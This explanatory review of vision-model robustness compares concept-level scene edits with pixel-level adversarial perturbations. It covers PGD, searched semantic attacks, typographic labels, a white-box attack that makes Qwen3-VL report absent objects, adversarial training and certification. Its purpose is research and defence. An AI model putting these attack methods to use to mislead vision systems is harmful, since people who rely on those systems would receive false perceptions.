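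Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared photographs in which an object appears with its usual companions and photographs in which it appears with unusual ones. They measured how usual a pair is by

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)),

where p is the share of pictures that show a thing or a pair of things. If a toaster appears in one picture in 100, a microwave in one in 100 and both together in one in 1,000, the pair occurs ten times as often as chance would predict, and its NPMI is 1/3. A pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts scores 0.

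They tested object detectors, self-supervised networks, CLIP-type models and a multimodal language model. All did worse with unusual companions, by 5.4 points for one detector and up to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The gap was smaller for larger models, but more pre-training data didn't reduce it. The photographs in the two groups differ in more than the companions, so the team also generated 5,523 scenes with controlled contents. Training models on pictures with deliberately unusual objects pasted in reduced the gap by up to 23.0 points on the generated scenes but by at most 1.6 on real photographs, so the gap on generated scenes is a poor guide to the gap on real ones.

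Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, did use local edits. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's reliance on context is

R = error rate on the erased object − error rate on the unrelated object.

Erasing leaves marks in both cases, so their effects should largely cancel. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The score also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs. The method shows whether context alone can produce a "yes", but not whether a model needs the context to recognise an object that is present.

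Their results suggest that general accuracy is a poor predictor of reliance on context. When 18 models were ranked by their errors on randomly chosen objects and by how often they reported absent objects that would fit the scene, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.15. Reliance on context was also a poor predictor of reliance on written text in the picture. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models worst at reading text in the test, wasn't fooled by misleading labels pasted into a picture because it couldn't read them, so a model can become easier to mislead as it gets more capable. All 40 models in the study are open, and the findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

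*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, from 2026, describes a test in which an unmodified model reported an absent object in 61.2% of pictures that showed only its background and in 64.8% of pictures from which the object had been erased. Extra training against such errors lowered these rates to between 12% and 23%, although, as with the pasted objects, the improvement on constructed pictures may not extend to ordinary photographs.

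## How concept-level transformations differ from pixel-level adversarial perturbations

A pixel-level adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values that makes a classifier fail even though the picture looks the same as the original. Finding one requires a search.

Write x for the picture, with every colour value scaled to run from 0 to 1, y for the right class, and L for the loss. The search looks for the change δ that solves

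maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change small, and there are two common ways to measure its size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two pictures (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Some attacks look for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's answer instead of fixing ε in advance.

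Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The gradient of the loss shows whether each colour value should go up or down. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε),

which moves every value by a small amount α in the harmful direction and then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

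Such small changes can have a large effect because they all shift the classifier's output in the same direction. Suppose a picture has 150,528 colour values, and the log-odds of the right class rise or fall by 0.001 for each unit of change in any one of them. Random changes of 8/255, up or down, mostly cancel out and typically shift the log-odds by about 0.01. If each change is instead chosen to lower the log-odds, they fall by 4.7, which takes a probability of 0.99 to below 0.5.

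Current vision-language models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL with full access to its weights, changing no colour value in an image by more than 4/255. In 38.2% of cases, the model named an object that wasn't there, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real one was.

### Five points of difference

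| | Concept-level transformation | Pixel-level perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of change | A person picks the concept and the style | A search picks the change for each picture and classifier |
| Size | Large, but only inside the mask | Small, but usually over the whole picture |
| Visibility | Usually obvious | Usually invisible |
| Name | "Road to snow" | None |
| Result | Average over pictures and styles | Worst case within the limit, or close to it |

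A person chooses the concept-level edit in advance, so every classifier can be tested on the same pictures. A pixel-level attack searches for a different perturbation for each classifier, so the tests of two classifiers share only the limit ε. The search may also miss the worst change, so the measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better search can lower the measured value.

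Naming the concept behind a failure matters most when fixing the classifier. If the classifier fails on snowy roads, an engineer can collect photographs of snowy roads. A successful pixel perturbation δ shows that the classifier can fail on images close to this picture, but not whether the grass, the ball or something else was responsible.

We can compare the sizes of the two kinds of change using Euclidean distance. A 224 by 224 picture with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. If n of them change by the same amount d, the distance between the original and changed pictures is d√n. For a new surface, the table uses an assumed change of 100/255 in each colour value, a plausible step from grey asphalt to pale snow.

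| Change | Largest change to one value | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Every pixel by 8/255 | 8/255 | 12.2 |
| A signboard of 100 pixels | 100/255 | 6.8 |
| A sheet of paper over 10% of the picture | 100/255 | 48.1 |
| A road over 30% of the picture | 100/255 | 83.3 |

In Euclidean distance, the snowy road is about seven times as far from the original as the 8/255 perturbation, and its largest change to any pixel is 12.5 times as big. The distant signboard is a less clear case. It changes so few pixels that its total distance is modest, but each of those pixels changes far more than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. Defences against pixel-level attacks cover only changes within their limit, so any protection they give against snow is a side effect.

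### Searches over visible changes

A search can also choose among large, visible changes. Researchers call this a semantic adversarial attack, and it falls between pixel-level and concept-level tests.

The simplest example is a change of colour. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. They shifted all the hues in a picture by the same amount round the colour wheel and made the colours stronger or weaker, but left the brightness alone, so that a frog might turn blue but would still be recognisable as a frog. For each picture they tried up to 1,000 random shifts and stopped at the first that changed the classifier's answer.

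Repeated random hue shifts cut a VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, but the first shift changed its answer on only a little over 14% of pictures. Nearly all the difference comes from the repeated tries. If every new hue had a 14% chance of changing the answer, at least one of thirty tries would succeed 99% of the time. Some pictures took many more tries because pictures vary in how easily a hue shift changes the answer.

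The restyling test could also report a worst case by counting a picture as failed if any of the fourteen styles causes the classifier to misclassify it. Suppose each style causes errors on 10% of the pictures. The worst-case drop in accuracy is 10 points if every style affects the same pictures, about 77 points if the styles act independently, and up to 100 points if the affected pictures overlap as little as possible. The average drop is 10 points in all three cases.

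Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, attacked ImageNet classifiers by recolouring images in more natural colours. They used a program that colours black-and-white photographs and accepts hints about the colour at particular spots. A gradient search adjusted the hints until the classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. To keep the images believable, the team fixed the colours in regions where the program's predictions were most certain. Roads, for instance, are nearly always grey, while an umbrella can be any colour. The attack therefore tends to leave unchanged the surfaces that a concept-level test is designed to change.

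A second attack used a form of style transfer to add texture from a picture of the wrong class. Both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time on the three networks they targeted. Viewers saw an altered picture beside its original for three seconds and picked the one they thought was the real photograph. They picked the altered one in 43 to 48% of trials for the colour attack and 41 to 43% for the texture attack. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

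With the colour restrictions removed, the search produced a picture in which a grey road had turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it "tench". Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the blue resembled the sea. But the whole picture had also taken on a tint, which could also have affected the label. Restyling only the road as water, one of the fourteen styles in the 2021 study, would test their explanation without the tint.

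An edit that changes a nameable attribute can also include changes that are hard to name. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacked networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. An image generator first changed one attribute of a face, such as hair colour or glasses. The attack then blended the generator's internal features for the original and edited faces, using a search to choose the blend separately at each position, to try to make the network accept the face as a particular other person.

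For every face, the searched blends succeeded with at least one of 17 attributes. Without the search, the edits succeeded for at most 0.31% of faces, even counting the best attribute for each. So the networks were not mistaking people for each other because of blonde hair. The edit only provided the range of blends to search, so it would be wrong to describe the result as "sensitivity to hair colour". The same caution applies to any semantic attack that uses a search, unless the edit also causes errors without it.

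An attacker could also use gradients to decide where each simulated snowflake falls, instead of scattering flakes at random as the ordinary snow corruption does. The flakes would cover the parts of the picture that most affect one particular classifier's output. A high error rate on such snow is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform in an average snowfall, because where real flakes fall doesn't depend on the classifier.

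The paper label reading "iPod" that made CLIP misclassify a teapot and a mug is called a typographic attack. A person chooses the word, so the attack needs no search, gradients or access to the network. Like a concept-level transformation, the label is large and visible, but it adds an object to the scene and is meant to mislead. The earlier result for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the attack works only on models that can read text.

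### Whether adversarial training helps

The standard defence against pixel-level attacks is adversarial training. It replaces the ordinary training loss with the loss after an attack:

minimise over the weights w: average of max L(f_w(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The training program adversarially perturbs the pixels in each batch of pictures and adjusts the network's weights to classify the perturbed versions correctly. In the results below, a pixel-robust network is one trained this way.

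Networks robust to pixel-level perturbations did poorly against colour shifts found by search. The accuracy of the one that Hosseini and Poovendran tested fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, hardly better than the VGG16's 5.7%. A VGG16 trained on randomly colour-shifted pictures kept 69.1%, so suitable training can reduce this weakness. However, that network was trained on the same kind of change used in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would do better on other kinds.

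Qiu and colleagues compared the two kinds of change more directly, using photographs of ten people. Their pixel-robust network correctly classified 86.7% of unaltered pictures, 46.7% after a pixel-level attack with a limit of 8/255, and 10% after attribute edits. An ordinary network correctly classified 93.3% of unaltered pictures and 0% after attribute edits.

These percentages all match whole numbers out of thirty (28, 26, 14 and 3), so the test may have used as few as thirty pictures. If it did, and if the two results are treated as unrelated, an approximate 95% interval for the gap between 46.7% and 10% would run from about 16 to 57 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Guessing among ten people would also give 10%.

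The results of the colour and texture attacks by Bhattad and colleagues are more mixed. The team used a ResNet-50 to make the altered pictures, then tested them on two larger ResNets, one ordinary and one robust to pixel-level perturbations.

| Attack, made on a ResNet-50 | Errors of ordinary ResNet-152 (%) | Errors of pixel-robust ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, four versions | 6.5–17.4 | 10.0–19.4 |
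| Texture, four versions | 10.9–22.3 | 2.1–6.9 |
| Two pixel-level attacks | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Pixel-robust training clearly reduced the errors from texture but not those from colour. All the rates are low because the search targeted a different network. A direct attack on either ResNet-152 would probably succeed far more often, so the table doesn't measure the worst-case robustness of these two models.

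### Coarse and fine changes

In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for this difference. They attacked classifiers through BigGAN, an image generator. Changing the activity in its early layers alters large features, such as the shape of a mountain, while changing it in the late layers alters fine detail and texture.

Each test started with a generated picture and a random wrong class. A gradient search looked for changes to the generator's activity that would make the classifier choose that class, and the program gradually relaxed a limit on the size of the changes until the search succeeded. The team scaled each change by how much that part of the generator normally varies. One person who didn't know the study's purpose judged whether the original label still fitted each changed picture, and the team dropped the pictures where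 it didn't.

The table gives the average size of the change needed to produce the wrong answer, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (ℓ2) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, pixel-robust (ℓ∞) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
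| EfficientNet, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Adversarial training is counterproductive only against coarse semantic changes, made in the first six layers, although Dunn and colleagues conclude that it is counterproductive against semantic changes in general. Coarse changes misled the pixel-robust networks when they were about a third as large as those needed to mislead the ordinary ResNet-50. For fine detail, the pixel-robust networks withstood changes 14 to 19 times as large as the ordinary network did. An attacker free to use every layer would also find the ordinary network easier to mislead, because the pixel-robust networks withstood changes more than eight times as large when the search could use them all.

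The EfficientNet had no adversarial training, but it matched the pixel-robust networks when the search could use all layers and was about three times as robust to coarse changes. A better network trained in other ways can apparently gain much of the benefit of adversarial training without its drawbacks.

Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks depend mainly on texture and similar fine cues. Adversarial training makes those cues unreliable, so a pixel-robust network has to depend on larger features, some of which are just as accidental as the fine ones. This account fits the table and the results for borrowed texture in the previous experiment. It fits less well with the view that ImageNet networks use local shape, unless contours also count as fine detail.

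The test isn't concept-level, because a change to an early layer can alter the animal as well as the field behind it. All the pictures were also artificial, and there was only one labeller. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, adversarial training neither improved nor worsened robustness to coarse changes. In earlier work that Dunn and colleagues cite, pixel-robust classifiers handled artificial fog less well and had little robustness to several hand-designed kinds of damage absent from their training.

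### Adversarial training and backgrounds

The large features that a pixel-robust network uses can include the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares twenty adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on five datasets, including ImageNet-9 and RIVAL10. The adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds. This agrees with the noise tests on RIVAL10 described earlier, in which pixel-robust ResNets were the least sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise around it.

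The paper also shows theoretically that training against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, or ℓ2 attacks should increase reliance on spurious features. Training against ℓ∞ attacks should do so only if the spurious features are larger in scale than the features that define the class.

To see why the norm matters, suppose a network adds up two pieces of evidence for "cow". The animal's coat always adds 1 in favour of the right answer. The background adds 1 in 90% of pictures and subtracts 1 in the rest. An attacker can shift this pair of numbers by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2 without changing what a person sees.

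A network that gives the coat a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0 has a score of 1. The attack lowers the score to −0.2, so the network is wrong every time. If the weights are instead 0.8 for the coat and 0.6 for the background, the attack still lowers the score by 1.2, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But when the background points to the same class as the coat, the score starts at 1.4 and ends at 0.2, so the network is still right. Accuracy under attack therefore rises from 0 to 90%.

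Using the background makes a classifier less reliable even when nobody attacks it. For a cow on a beach, the score falls from 1 to 0.2, so any further difficulty can change the answer.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of 1.2, the attacker can shift each piece of evidence by 1.2, which lowers the score by 1.2 times the sum of the weights. Neither piece is larger than 1.2, so adding the background doesn't help. If the background contributed 2 instead of 1, it would exceed the shift, and training would again favour using it.

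*Explicit Tradeoffs* also shows that spurious correlations can make a network more robust to pixel-level attacks if the test pictures contain the same correlations as the training pictures. In this example, a good score under attack is therefore no evidence that the network has stopped using the grass.

These findings suggest two opposing effects for concept-level restyling. If only the fine pattern matters, a graffiti texture on the road should disrupt a pixel-robust network less than an ordinary one. But the pixel-robust network may rely more on the road as a whole, so changing the road's colour may disrupt it more. None of these studies restyled one concept and compared the two kinds of network, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger. Running matched ordinary and pixel-robust ResNets on the masks from the 2021 study would be a fairly easy way to find out.

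### Guarantees against changes

Certification is meant to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same for every change within a calculated range. A search that finds no damaging change doesn't prove this, because it may have missed one.

Randomised smoothing is a common method. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes the most frequent answer. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of the top two classes and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use the standard formula for the ℓ2 distance within which the smoothed answer is safe:

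R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of σ = 0.5 on every colour value, a top share of 0.9 and a runner-up share of 0.1, R is about 0.64. The snowy road in the earlier calculation is 83 away. To reach it with the same shares, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 65, on colour values that only run from 0 to 1.

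Certifying larger changes therefore requires describing them differently. Some methods certify rotations and shifts, which have exact formulas. Others certify changes in an image generator's internal representation. This approach can cover weather or facial features, but it needs training pictures for each kind of change.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* uses words instead of those pictures. The method takes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". CLIP computes a list of numbers for each description, and the two lists define a plane. The method takes CLIP's list for the picture and rotates the part that lies in this plane from the first description towards the second, leaving the rest unchanged.

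At angle φ, the lead of one class over another is

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C come from the picture and the class names. The answer can change only at an angle where some lead reaches zero, and ordinary trigonometry gives all these angles exactly. Suppose gyoza leads samosa by 0.3 cos φ − 0.4 sin φ + 0.1. The lead is 0.4 at the start and reaches zero at about 48 degrees, so samosa can't overtake gyoza before that.

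For one photograph of gyoza, the certified answer changed to "samosa" 77% of the way to "triangular". Moving towards "on a plate" never changed it. The same test could be applied to a fire truck, using the descriptions "on a road" and "on a snowy road".

This guarantee covers movement through CLIP's lists of numbers, not every real photograph that fits the words. The list for a photograph of a truck on snow may lie off the certified path. The paper allows for this with a budget, δ, which is a distance between lists rather than a change to pixels. If the leading class stays far enough ahead, the predicted class stays the same for every list within δ of the path. But a larger δ leaves less of the path certified, and the paper doesn't measure how large δ needs to be for real pictures.

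The team also compared the certified paths with sequences of real photographs, ordered by how well CLIP matched them to the description. The share of the path on which the classifier's answer stayed the same differed between the two by 0 to about 27 percentage points, with the largest differences for aircraft seen from different viewpoints. Some of the zeros are uninformative because the answer never changed along the real sequence either.

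### Models that name their concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named attributes and then predicts the class from that list alone. This should make its reasoning easier to inspect. Relying on the list might also filter out irrelevant changes to the picture, or make the classifier fragile whenever one of the named attributes changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested both possibilities with an image generator that has switches for named concepts. They either flipped some of the switches or added noise to the generator's input code, which changes the picture smoothly but doesn't correspond to a named concept. The noise resembles a pixel-level perturbation in that respect, but it isn't one, because its size limit applies to the generator's code and not to the pixels.

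One study compared a ResNet-50 with a bottleneck version of the same network. When a search chose the changes, the bottleneck version was more robust to changes in the code but less robust to changes in the concepts. With random changes to pictures of birds, the bottleneck version's prediction changed more often in every test, but only the result for five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even that result is weaker than it seems, because the significance test treated five random samples as independent although they came from one pool and could overlap.

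Naming more concepts didn't steadily improve the results. On RIVAL10 with 27 concepts, the largest set of random flips changed 9.29% of the bottleneck's answers and 9.42% of the ordinary network's. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%. The team used only pictures on which both models initially agreed. All the pictures were artificial, so the results may differ for photographs.

### Security and ordinary use

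The two tests apply to different threats. The pixel-level test is relevant when an attacker can alter the image file between the camera and the classifier, or can upload their own file. It assumes the attacker can control every pixel precisely. The Qwen3-VL experiment also gave the attacker full access to the classifier's weights, which makes the attack stronger than many real attackers could manage. The experiment didn't require the changes to survive compression or resizing.

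An attacker who can't edit the image file can still change the scene, perhaps by painting a road, covering a signboard or attaching a paper label. These changes don't need to be invisible, so assuming a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes gives no protection. The usual average understates the risk, which depends on the worst result over all the visible changes the attacker could make. Finding that result requires a search over concepts and styles.

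In ordinary use, nobody is choosing the surface to cause an error. Write p_s for the share of pictures with surface s and a_s for the classifier's accuracy on them. The accuracy to expect is then

Σ_s p_s · a_s.

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of fire trucks on asphalt, 70% on snow and 40% on graffiti, and these surfaces make up 89%, 10% and 1% of the pictures. Its expected accuracy is just under 92%. Weighting the three surfaces equally would give 68%. An attacker who could choose the surface under each truck could reduce accuracy to 40%, or lower if the classifier misses on snow some of the trucks it recognises on graffiti.
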